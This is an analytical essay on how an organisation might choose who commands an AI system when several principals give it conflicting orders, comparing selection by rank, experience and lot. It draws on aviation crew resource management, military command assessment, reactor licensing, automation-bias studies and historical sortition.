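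That suggests an easy precaution for AI systems. In a warehouse, the shift supervisor could give the routine orders while the manager monitors them, so that the person best placed to spot a mistake also has the standing to correct it. If the manager gives every order herself, someone junior has to catch her errors.

The board's review also gives some evidence against changing commanders every few hours. Among the accidents for which it had the relevant records, 73% happened on the crew's first day together and 44% on their first flight together. Each percentage is based on only about 15 accidents.

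### Tenerife and the reply from aviation

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway at Los Rodeos airport in Tenerife, and 583 people died. The captain of the KLM aircraft, Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, ran the airline's 747 training. About two months earlier, he had conducted the 747 qualification check of his first officer, Klaas Meurs.

As the captain began to open the throttles, Meurs pointed out that they didn't have clearance from air traffic control. The captain stopped and told him to request it. The controller then gave them a route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. The captain started the take-off while Meurs was still reading the route back, and this time Meurs did not stop him. Moments later the flight engineer, who had overheard a radio exchange, asked whether the Pan Am aircraft had left the runway. The captain answered firmly that it had.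 The two planes collided about 15 seconds later.

Specialists call the difference in standing between a leader and subordinates an authority gradient. When it is steep, a junior tends to hint or ask where a colleague of equal standing would object. The Tenerife collision is the standard example, although fog also hid the aircraft from each other, and two radio messages that might have warned the crew blocked each other out. Spanish investigators mainly blamed the captain's decision to take off without clearance, while the Dutch authorities placed more weight on radio misunderstandings.

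Choosing by experience instead of rank wouldn't have helped, because it would have put the same man in command. Van Zanten, the captain, had roughly 1,500 hours on the 747, and Meurs had fewer than 100. Van Zanten had a high rank and a reputation for expertise, and either can silence people.

The airlines responded by keeping the captain in charge and changing how crews talk to each other. In December 1978 a United Airlines flight ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem, and ten people died. The safety board then recommended training captains to involve their crews in decisions and other crew members to be more assertive. United started the first full programme of this kind in the United States in 1981. The method became known as crew resource management, and the Federal Aviation Administration later made it compulsory for US airlines.

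The training teaches juniors to state the concern, repeat it more bluntly if nothing happens, and then propose a specific action. Some operators add a two-challenge rule, under which the first officer takes the controls if the captain fails to respond to two clear challenges, much as if the captain were unconscious. Otherwise, the captain keeps final authority.

*Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) pooled 16 evaluations of the training and found large improvements in participants' attitudes and behavior and a medium-sized gain in knowledge. It is much harder to establish whether the training prevents crashes, because crashes are rare and airlines improved their aircraft, simulators and warning systems over the same decades.

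The method is harder to copy with an AI system in one respect. A first officer can reach the controls, but the booking system may not take instructions from the clerk who notices that the manager has held the wrong lorry. The company could let any member of the warehouse staff pause an order for five minutes while the manager reads the objection and decides. The system could also raise objections itself, but AI models have shown some deference to high-status speakers, so the designer shouldn't rely on it to challenge the manager. However, staff who disagree with the manager could use the pause to delay every order, and a manager who sees 30 objections a day will soon stop reading them.

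### Grades earned on other work

Crew resource management assumes that the person in charge can at least tell whether an objection is good. Airline captains can, because they spent years as first officers in similar cockpits. The sales director earned her rank by selling, and no one tested her on the booking system before promoting her.

How much this matters depends on how closely rank tracks the ability to command the system. Suppose the correlation between the two is $\rho$, and both follow a bell curve. The highest-ranking of $n$ candidates will then be, on average,

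$$\rho\, m_n$$

standard deviations better than the average candidate, where $m_n$ is the expected highest value in $n$ random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 0.85 for three candidates and 1.54 for ten. With ten candidates and a correlation of 0.5, choosing by rank gains about 0.77 standard deviations, half of what a perfect test would achieve. With a correlation of zero, it does no better than a lot. In the warehouse, hours with the system fall as grade rises. If those hours are a fair measure of ability, choosing by rank does worse than a lot.

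The correlation may be negative elsewhere too, since promotion often takes people away from hands-on work just as a new system arrives. It is probably higher where the commander mainly sets priorities, for the reasons that favor the sales director in the dispute over the lorry.

Armed forces face an extra difficulty because people outside the officer corps hold much of their technical knowledge. Under Army policy, no civilian except the president may exercise command, although a civilian employee may have general supervision of an installation such as Dugway Proving Ground, a test site in Utah. One reason for the restriction is that military law binds commanders in ways that don't apply to most civilian employees. But the restriction also means that a civilian engineer who knows exactly when a targeting model fails can advise the unit that uses the model and can't command that unit.

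Piellusch and Galvin direct much of their criticism at the divide between officers and enlisted personnel. They distinguish positional power, which comes with a post or grade, from personal power, which comes from things like expertise and good information. They point out that military organisations already work around the divide by giving sergeants major far more influence than their pay grade suggests. Some support organisations also pair a military director with a civilian deputy who provides continuity and special expertise, or a civilian director with a military deputy, and write down who is responsible for what. Their War Room essay has no data on how well such pairs perform. For an AI system, the written division of duties is the part worth copying, because without it the system would again have two bosses.

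The US Army has started to bring technical knowledge into its rank structure. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command* that the first warrant officers in a new specialty, Robotics Technician Integrator, graduated in early October 2026, and that some will join experimental units. Warrant officers are eligible to command, but even the most senior ranks below a newly commissioned second lieutenant. The Army has also given higher rank to people who already have the knowledge. In June 2025 it made four technology executives, including Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. Such appointments weaken the claim that rank reflects years of tested service.

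### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In autumn 2026 the US Defense Department chose the rank of its top officer for autonomous systems before it chose the officer. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September and said a four-star officer (a full general or admiral) would lead it. A memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending President Trump a nominee, and a date of 1 October 2027 for a first working version of the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate would have to confirm the nominee.

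The temporary leaders have different backgrounds. Owen West, a Marine Corps veteran and former energy trader, is chief executive of Project Agincourt, the team preparing the new command. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer who previously led the development of unmanned boats and aircraft. As an enlisted sailor, he ranks below every officer in the Navy. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), West handles strategic risk, resources and scale, while Strasiser handles operational problems and the use of the machines in combat. The department gave Strasiser a role in the design work, where he has direct experience of such systems, but reserved the permanent post for someone of a higher grade.

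Despite its name, the command's approved mission is largely about supply. Vincent quotes the memo's aim to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" by bringing the armed forces and industry together. Hegseth also wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those the Army and Navy use to equip and train their forces.

Several organisations will share this work. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a small Pentagon office would handle technology development and early testing, while a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. The individual services would still spend most of the equipment money. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service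 will also create a component command. The Army already has a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, which a three-star general will lead. Its first tasks include developing units for autonomous artillery, watercraft and obstacle clearing, according to Lawrence.

Sources disagree on whether a new combatant command needs a statute. Vincent reports that it does, but The National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, though its special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. A Senate committee's defense bill would authorise a similar command with its own budget line and authority over operational tests, but with narrower purchasing powers than Hegseth wants. The memo's fallback is for the defense secretary to delegate whatever authority he already has.

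American law mostly separates acquisition from operational command. The services recruit, train and equip forces, and the combatant commands direct them in operations. An officer in charge of acquisition influences what a drone can do and which settings it arrives with. The person commanding the drone during an operation will usually be in the unit flying it, several grades lower. The Special Operations Command is an exception because it both buys its own equipment and directs some missions, and the new command may end up with a similar mix of duties.

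High rank makes good sense for acquisition, where the commander has to compete with other four-star officers for money and people, and a colonel would usually lose. Rank is much less useful for deciding who should direct the machines in use. At the logistics company, the head of IT may well outrank the warehouse manager and choose the warehouse's booking system, but that doesn't give her the right to send out lorries.

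## Choosing the commander by experience

If the logistics company ranked people by demonstrated ability, the shift supervisor would probably command the booking system. She has spent 900 hours on it, far more than the warehouse manager or the sales director, so she should know best which of its bookings to distrust. But the company first has to decide what counts as experience, and each of the usual measures can rank the wrong person first.

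### What to measure

Years of service are the easiest measure of experience to look up, but they mostly show how long someone has stayed. A dispatcher with 25 years in freight may have spent 24 of them working with paper schedules. In that time he learned which customers complain and which ones leave, which may still help him set priorities, but he learned almost nothing about the booking system.

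Hours on the system are a better measure, although some hours teach much more than others. Suppose the system ran smoothly for 850 of the supervisor's 900 hours. If the company called in the manager whenever something broke, she spent most of her 400 hours dealing with failures and has had far more practice at the part of the job that needs a commander.

A licence, like a pilot's rating, only shows who is eligible, and its holder may have lost skill since passing. A scored test can order the eligible people by score, and it can include failures that rarely come up in ordinary work. However, candidates prepare for the questions they expect, and a test that measures ability badly may be little better than drawing lots.

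A record of results looks like the most honest measure, but it can mislead when people handle different cases. Suppose the supervisor and the manager each made 100 decisions about doubtful loads:

| | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | All cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 81 of 90 (90%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 86% |
| Manager | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67% |

The manager did better on both kinds of case. She looks worse overall only because she took most of the hard ones.

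An AI system makes such records even harder to interpret, because the system does much of the work. If its bookings are right 95% of the time, someone who approves all of them unread will also be right 95% of the time. A useful record would cover only the cases where the system was wrong or the person overruled it, and there may be very few of those. For some decisions, nobody can keep a record at all. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, point out that a government that starts a war can't know what would have happened if it hadn't.

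Good results in one job may also fail to carry over to the next. The Peter principle, named after a 1969 book by Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull, holds that organisations keep promoting people for success in their present job until they reach one they do badly. Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue tested the idea in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), using performance records of sales workers at 131 firms. The best sellers were more likely to become managers, but among those promoted, people with higher earlier sales got worse results from their staff. Workers who often shared credit for sales with colleagues tended to manage better, but the firms gave this little weight.

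The study suggests that firms set a lower bar for promoting their star sellers, not that selling well makes someone a bad manager, since a mediocre seller who gets promoted probably has some other strength that the firm noticed. Firms may do this knowingly, because the hope of promotion makes everyone sell harder. The warehouse could easily make the same mistake, because entering bookings quickly is a different skill from deciding which of two colleagues' orders the system should follow.

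### Fire commanders and reactor operators

Some organisations routinely rank people by qualification. The Incident Command System grew out of California's 1970 wildfires, when the agencies fighting them struggled to work together. It is now the standard way for US emergency services to organise a response. The first responder to arrive takes command, however junior, and keeps it until someone better qualified takes over or the incident ends. Rank in a home agency doesn't carry over, so a chief may work under a captain who holds the right qualification.

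The agencies that fight wildfires grade incidents from type 5, a small fire that a handful of people can put out, to type 1, the largest and most complex. A candidate for incident commander takes courses and completes a task book, in which qualified evaluators sign off tasks they have watched the candidate perform, many of them on real fires. This handles the problem of counting hours fairly well, because quiet days add nothing to the task book. The grades also let command pass to someone more qualified when a fire becomes too large or complex for the current commander.

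A better-qualified person doesn't automatically take command on arrival. She can take over, leave the present commander in place and monitor, or ask for someone else. If she takes over, the outgoing commander first briefs her, face to face where possible, on the situation, the objectives, the people and equipment assigned, and the work done so far. They then tell everyone on the incident who is in command and from what time.

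An AI system needs that announcement as much as the firefighters do. If the manager takes over from the supervisor at 2 p.m., the booking system should follow the supervisor until the recorded time and the manager after that. The manager also needs the briefing because the supervisor may have given the system standing instructions that the manager has never seen.

The Incident Command System has been used for decades, which is some evidence in its favor. But it is hard to prove that better-qualified commanders get better results, because nobody can fight the same fire twice under different commanders.

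At US nuclear power stations, Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules allow only licensed operators to work a reactor's controls, and the people who direct them must hold a senior reactor operator licence. Candidates must pass a written examination and an operating test, and the licence covers a particular plant for up to six years. In an emergency, staff may depart from the plant's own licence conditions to protect the public, but at least one licensed senior operator must approve the step first, and a vice-president without that licence can't approve it instead.

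The rules also require operators to stay in practice. To remain active, a senior operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before taking charge again. Operators also take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written exam in each retraining cycle, which lasts up to two years.

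A company could easily copy the recency rule by removing anyone who hasn't used the booking system for three months from the eligibility pool. The limit to one plant suggests a similar rule for new versions of an AI model, which may behave so differently that the company should treat them as new plants and test its commanders again.

### The US Army's command assessment

In 2019 the US Army began testing its candidates for battalion command directly. A battalion has several hundred soldiers and is usually led by a lieutenant colonel. A central board had long chosen these commanders largely from their files, and Spain's *The Army's NFL Combine* (2020) says the new programme was meant to refine the board's results. The board still rated the officers first, and those with the highest ratings went through four-day assessments in January and February 2020. These included cognitive, non-cognitive,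 physical, verbal and written tests, according to the U.S. Army's *Battalion Commander Assessment Program* (2019).

The Command Assessment Program started with about 750 officers and within five years was assessing almost 2,000 people at a time, according to the U.S. Army's *Command Assessment Program aligns with Human Resources Command*. It expanded to include colonels, sergeants major and some civilian posts. The programme was partly meant to reduce bias, and it relied heavily on evaluations by peers, who can see things that a superior misses. Assessors could find a candidate "Not Yet Certified for Command". The U.S. Army's *CAP25 closes with largest assessment of candidates to date* reports that in that round the Army began telling such candidates the result after their interviews.

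It is much harder to establish whether the tests picked better commanders, and the number of candidates doesn't show this. The Army would need to compare battalions led by officers who did well on the tests with battalions led by officers who did badly, but most of the officers it rejected never got a battalion.

Two weaknesses became visible, the first of which was pressure from senior officers. MOAA's *Army Secretary Formally Establishes Service’s Command Review Program* reports that General Charles Hamilton, who led Army Materiel Command, intervened for a candidate whom the assessors had found unfit and ranked among the lowest in her peer group. He arranged a second evaluation, and the Army later removed him from his command. Critics took the case as proof that the system was open to favoritism, though his removal also shows that the Army would defend a test result against a four-star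 general.

The other weakness was that a test can rank only the people who take it, so it will miss the best candidate if that person declines. In 2024, 54% of eligible officers declined to take part in the battalion assessment, up from an average of about 40% since 2019, according to Task & Purpose's *Army Command Assessment Program*. Most of those surveyed gave personal and family reasons, such as being close to retirement, so the test itself may not have been why they declined.

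The Army made the programme permanent on 16 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. That summer the new Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, withdrew its official status and ordered a review, and by early September the Army had cancelled it (Army Times' *Army cancels Biden era promotion program aimed at eliminating bias* (2025)). Task & Purpose's *Army ends Command Assessment Program* reports that the Army returned to selection based on reviews by superiors, which one former officer compared to choosing leaders from "the equivalent of two tweets". The cancellation shows that a ranking by test depends on leaders who want to keep it, and that those leaders may change long before anyone has enough data to judge the results. It isn't evidence that the tests worked badly.

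### When one expert should decide alone

Even with a reliable measure of ability, the company has to decide how much more authority the best person should get. It can calculate this precisely for one simple kind of question.

Suppose the question is whether a lorry's load is wrong, and several people answer yes or no. Person $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, and their mistakes are independent of one another. Both answers are equally likely beforehand, and both kinds of mistake cost the same. By Bayes' rule, each "yes" multiplies the odds that the load is wrong by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and each "no" divides the odds by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best method is a weighted vote in which each person has the weight

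$$w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in 1982. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. Someone who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the group should count their "yes" as a "no". The expert should decide alone when

$$w_{\text{expert}}>\sum_{\text{others}}w_i$$

because the others then can't outvote the expert even if they all agree.

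Say the supervisor is right 90% of the time and two colleagues are each right 70% of the time. Her weight is 2.20 and theirs are 0.85 each, or 1.69 together, so she should decide alone and the company will be right 90% of the time. If each of the three had an equal vote, the majority would be right only 86.8% of the time:

$$0.9\,(1-0.3^2)+0.1\times0.7^2=0.868$$

With a third colleague at 70%, the others' combined weight is 2.54. The three of them should now overrule the supervisor, but only when they are unanimous. The company is then right 91.0% of the time:

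$$0.9\,(1-0.3^3)+0.1\times0.7^3=0.910$$

Consulting three more people therefore prevents one mistake in every hundred decisions. That often won't be worth their time, which is a good argument for letting the best person command alone.

A company's records rarely measure an expert's accuracy precisely enough for this calculation. With two colleagues who are each right 70% of the time, the expert should decide alone if she is right more than about 84.5% of the time. With three such colleagues, the threshold rises to about 92.7%. If she has been right in 45 of 50 recorded cases, her true accuracy could plausibly be above or below either threshold.

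Independence matters even more. If the three colleagues all read the same faulty screen, they will always agree, and under the rule their unanimous vote will always outweigh the supervisor's. The company's accuracy then drops from 90% to 70%. Counting their three votes as one would fix this, but someone would first have to notice that they share a source.

The theory also applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether the load is wrong, which someone can check by opening the doors. Whether the stock count matters more than the customer is mostly a question of priorities, and being accurate about loads doesn't entitle anyone to settle it.

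### Giving more weight to whoever predicts well

People often disagree about both facts and priorities. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied an AI system that acts for two or more principals who differ in what they want and what they expect to happen. They looked for Pareto-optimal policies, those for which no other policy would make one principal better off without making another worse off, as judged by each principal's initial beliefs.

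An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi covers principals who share the same beliefs. In that case the system should maximise a weighted sum of their benefits, and the weights never change. Critch and Russell proved that fixed weights are no longer enough when beliefs differ. The system should judge each principal's benefit by that principal's own view of the world, and multiply each weight by the probability that the principal had given to what the system has since observed:

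$$w_i^{\text{new}}\ \propto\ w_i^{\text{old}}\times P_i(\text{what happened})$$

Here the probability takes the system's own actions as given.

In their example, a robot will share a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green, but neither cares about the colour. If the robot always halves the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects $0.9\times30=27$. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is a bet on the colour. A robot that always weights their values equally would never follow that policy, because once it sees the cake, halving it gives a total of 40 rather than 30.

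The same arithmetic works in the warehouse. Suppose the manager gives the stock count an 80% chance of finishing on time on each of Monday and Tuesday, while the sales director gives it 40%. They start with equal weights, and the count finishes on time on both days. The manager's weight becomes $0.5\times0.8\times0.8=0.32$ and the director's becomes $0.5\times0.4\times0.4=0.08$. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the count had overrun on both days, they would be 0.1 and 0.9.

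The theorem describes a bargain that both principals would accept at the start, because each expects to win the bet. It resembles ranking by experience with the record updated every day, but the winner gets more of what she wants whether or not she is any good at giving orders. In the cake example, Alice gains by being right about a colour that has no bearing on how the cake should be shared.

The assumptions also fit a workplace poorly. The principals must know each other's beliefs and have finished trying to persuade each other. Critch and Russell left to later work the case where principals keep some control over the system after creating it. A manager and a director who send the system orders all day are in that situation. People can also influence the events they predict. For example, the manager could make the count finish on time by telling her staff to skip a shelf.

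The weights can also shift drastically. If ten events happened that the manager had considered 80% likely and the director 40% likely, the director's weight would fall to about 0.1%, and the system would practically ignore her customers. A company could use the scoring without the automatic shift by recording each candidate's predictions about deliveries and delays and consulting the scores when it next appoints a commander.

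### Do experienced people catch more of an AI system's mistakes?

A commander who knows an AI system well might notice its errors sooner, but she might also have stopped looking for them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's good advice in favor of one's own judgement.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people's background in AI relates to whether they rely on it too much or too little. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong.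 They scored each person's AI background from quiz questions, programming experience, use of AI applications and how much the person had heard about AI.

With other factors held constant, people with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. A commander with a little AI experience may therefore be a worse choice than one with none.

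The result is a limited guide to choosing commanders. The researchers measured how often people changed their answers, but changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so the 16% figure could reflect good judgement or stubbornness. Only 25 participants were at the expert end, having answered both quiz questions correctly.

A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), counted actual mistakes. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these cases and the civilians in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of cases.

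The cadets had more background in AI, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, the cadets still followed it less often than the civilians (8.3% against 18.2%). AI background itself made no significant difference. Military training may have helped, or the academy may attract people who trust their own eyes. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and public experience of AI changed a good deal in between. They argue that this three-year gap doesn't matter much for identifying aircraft, which is plausible, but the study can't test it.

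Experience at the task itself seems to protect people more reliably. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists rated this share of the mammograms correctly:

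| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups perform almost identically when the machine is right, so results from a week when it made few mistakes would hardly distinguish them. When the machine is wrong, the most experienced group is right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still errs more than half the time. The suggestions were simulated and three in ten were wrong, which is probably more than a hospital would tolerate, so the exact percentages won't carry over to ordinary practice.

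Other medical studies report similar results. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high among residents with more training as among those with less. The sample was too small for much confidence in the size of that effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites a 2005 finding that less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a computer disagreed.

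In the test closest to commanding an AI agent, *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Beginners in the programming language fixed 16.7% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

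There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own skill, so the percentages are rough. But if the contrast between the two kinds of experience holds more widely, the company should give more weight to knowledge of freight than to hours with the booking system.

Participants' confidence was a poor sign of whether they had caught the defect. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Attention also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Long periods without failures may therefore make a commander less vigilant,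 even though hours of experience are supposed to indicate vigilance.

Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent supervise it differently from new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites Anthropic data showing that new users let the agent run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grows with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often. They may have learned when to step in, or they may give it harder jobs that go wrong more often. The data don't show how many errors users let through.

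Expertise in the task can also distract a person from supervising. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most of the subject experts who were meant to oversee an AI grader began by marking the students' tests themselves and comparing the grades. This works for a small number of tests, but a supervisor who rebuilds every lorry schedule by hand to check the booking system gains nothing from the system. Some groups later found a better method, which was to concentrate on cases where they expected the AI to be weak, such as tests with full marks or none.

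The commander's situation may matter as much as her background. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when each correction took extra effort. So the company might gain more from a quick "hold this lorry" button than from a more experienced commander.

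None of these experiments involved a commander settling a dispute between several principals. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that the wider research is divided between conceptual arguments and controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Until someone runs a better experiment, a company can run a small one. It could plant a few wrong loads in a copy of the booking system, give each candidate an hour with it and count how many they find. This would measure the relevant skill more directly than counting logged hours.

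### Expertise that dates, and experts with other interests

What a candidate has learned about an AI system may stop being true when the supplier updates it. Lacey (2026) notes in *Humanity's Last Order* that AI companies now release new models every few months. A commander also cannot assume that a newer model is better at everything. In his essay for War on the Rocks, Nichols mentions a Claude model that solved a 30-hour robotics task in six attempts out of six but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Someone who had learned to trust the older model with quick tasks would be wrong to trust the newer one in the same way.

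A company that still wants to rank by hours could discount the old ones. With a half-life of $\tau$ months, $h$ hours that someone worked $t$ months ago count as

$$h\times2^{-t/\tau}$$

Suppose the supervisor worked her 900 hours about two years ago and the manager worked her 400 about three months ago. With a half-life of six months, the supervisor's hours count as 56 and the manager's as 283, which puts the manager ahead. The half-life is a guess, however, and it can decide the result. With a half-life of three years, the supervisor would still lead by 567 to 378.

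Knowledge of the work itself stays useful longer. Lacey expects AI to fully control the decisive early battles of future wars, and argues that officers will therefore need a deeper understanding of war than they have now. His forecast is speculative, but officers will need that understanding even if it is wrong, because the more of the execution a machine handles, the more a commander's contribution comes from knowing what to ask for.

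The people who know an AI system best may know too little about how others use it. Müller and colleagues distinguish the developers who build a military AI system from its users and from the integrators who fit it into an organisation. Their example is Japanese naval codes in the Second World War. Developers of codes can often show that the mathematics is sound, but in 1942 the users kept repeating the same codeword for a location, and American codebreakers worked out that it meant Midway. An expert who knew only the codes could have judged them secure and been wrong about the system as a whole.

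The people who know the system best often work for its supplier, which creates a conflict of interest. An engineer on loan from the software company may understand the warehouse's booking system better than anyone there. She may also hesitate to order a halt that would expose a fault in her employer's product, or favor a fix that requires a paid upgrade. Warehouse employees can have similar motives, since a supervisor who persuaded the warehouse to buy the system has a reputation to protect. It is safest for the supplier's staff to advise the commander without holding the post. Candidates from the warehouse should declare what they stand to gain, and someone else should review any decision they make to keep the system running after an error.

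A qualified commander still needs a formal appointment, even in organisations that take qualifications very seriously. When an outside team takes over a large wildfire, the agency responsible for the land gives the team's incident commander a written delegation of authority. A senior reactor operator's licence makes its holder eligible to direct a reactor, but the company that runs the plant still decides who is on shift.

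## Choosing the commander by lot

Rank and experience sometimes fail to separate the candidates. The warehouse manager and the shift supervisor might score within a point of each other on a test that is accurate only to about ten points, and each might have friends on the board. The company could then choose by lot. Few organisations do this today. *Elections-by-Lot as a Judicial Selection Mechanism* names the military draft and jury selection as the two major American examples, and neither chooses a leader. But several historical states filled important offices by lot, and in voting theory random choice has an advantage that very few other methods share.

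### Four procedures

The company could draw from everyone, draw from the people who qualify, draw only to break ties, or have people take turns.

Drawing from all 40 of the warehouse's staff gives each person one chance in 40, including someone who started on Monday. The draw includes people whom no manager would have put forward, but it suits a job that anyone can do, and commanding the booking system isn't one.

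A draw from the qualified first requires candidates to meet a minimum standard. *How to prevent leadership hubris* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020) describes how the University of Basel did this after powerful families had spent decades getting their own candidates made professors. A 1718 law required candidates to prove their qualifications. If two or three were eligible, a lot decided between them. If there were more, a lot divided the professors into three groups, each group nominated one person by secret vote, and a final lot picked the winner. The Coptic Church still chooses its pope by lot from three candidates.

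When a lot only breaks ties, rank or experience decides most cases. The US Army's rule of 1861 used its lottery this way, as the last step. How often chance decides depends on how finely the organisation measures. A test scored out of 100 will seldom produce an exact tie, while a pass-or-fail test ties everyone who passes. It would be sensible to treat scores as tied when they differ by less than the test's margin of error, in which case the manager and the supervisor would draw lots.

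Rotation shares the post without relying on chance. The Athenian generals at Marathon are said to have rotated command daily. Rotation also shares the post more evenly than repeated draws. If the company drew one of the same three people at random each week for 12 weeks, the chance of each person serving exactly four weeks would be only about 6.5%.

Under rotation, everyone knows in advance who will command each week. This helps people plan and train, but it also lets the sales director save a dubious request for the week when her friend is in charge. Athens combined rotation with lot. According to Aristotle, in *The Athenian Constitution*, the councillors from each of the ten tribes took a turn presiding over the city's Council, in an order set by lot. The company could also rotate command in a random order and draw each name only on the Monday morning, although everyone could still work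 out who had the last turn in each cycle.

### Making the draw checkable

People who lose a draw have little reason to accept the result if they suspect someone rigged it. Pulling a name from a hat convinces only those who were in the room and trust whoever folded the slips. Asking the booking system to pick a name is worse, because language models tend to give certain answers more often than others when asked for a random one, and an administrator could keep asking until the system gave the name they wanted.

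One solution is to use a random number that the company doesn't control. On Wednesday, for example, the company publishes a list of the candidates, with the manager numbered 0, the director 1 and the supervisor 2. It announces that it will divide the four-digit number from Saturday's state lottery by three and appoint the person whose number matches the remainder. If the lottery number is 7415, the remainder is 2 and the supervisor is appointed, which anyone can check by repeating the division. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has long used a more elaborate version to pick the committee that nominates its leaders.

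The order of these steps matters because if the company could rearrange the list after seeing the number, it could appoint anyone it liked. If it could draw again, it could keep drawing until it got a result it preferred. The number also needs a wide enough range to make the candidates' chances nearly equal. With a single digit from 0 to 9, the manager would win on 0, 3, 6 and 9, and each of the others on only three digits. With four digits, the manager's advantage shrinks to one outcome in 10,000.

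The candidates can also create the random number themselves. Each picks a secret number from 0 to 98 and publishes a fingerprint of it, made with a cryptographic hash function. This is a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Once all the fingerprints are public, everyone reveals their number, and the others check it against the fingerprint. The winner is the person whose place on the list equals

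$$(s_1+s_2+s_3) \bmod 3$$

where the $s_i$ are the secret numbers and "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by three. If the numbers are 52, 17 and 88, the sum is 157, the remainder is 1 and the director wins. Provided that at least one person chooses at random and keeps the number secret, all three are equally likely to win, even if the other two conspire. The candidates should add a long random string to their numbers before making the fingerprints, because otherwise a rival could compute all 99 possible fingerprints and look for a match.

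This method lets the last person to reveal work out who will win and then refuse to go on. The company could disqualify her and redraw between the other two, but if she was going to lose anyway, her refusal would give a friend in that pair a second chance. For most companies, the lottery number is simpler and safer.

### Athens, Rome and Venice

Athens in the fourth century BC filled most of its routine offices by lot, including all 500 seats on the Council. According to Aristotle, the citizens elected only the military treasurer, the commissioners of the festival fund, the superintendent of springs and all military officers. They could re-elect a general year after year, while most offices filled by lot were open to a person only once.

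The *Constitution of the Athenians*, an anonymous pamphlet once attributed to Xenophon, explains the exception for generals. It says ordinary Athenians saw that a bad general put everyone in danger, so they didn't ask for a share in those posts and left them to the most influential men. This is a hostile writer's account of other people's motives, but it fits the list of offices quite well, since the Athenians used the lot where an ordinary citizen could do the work and the city could survive a mistake.

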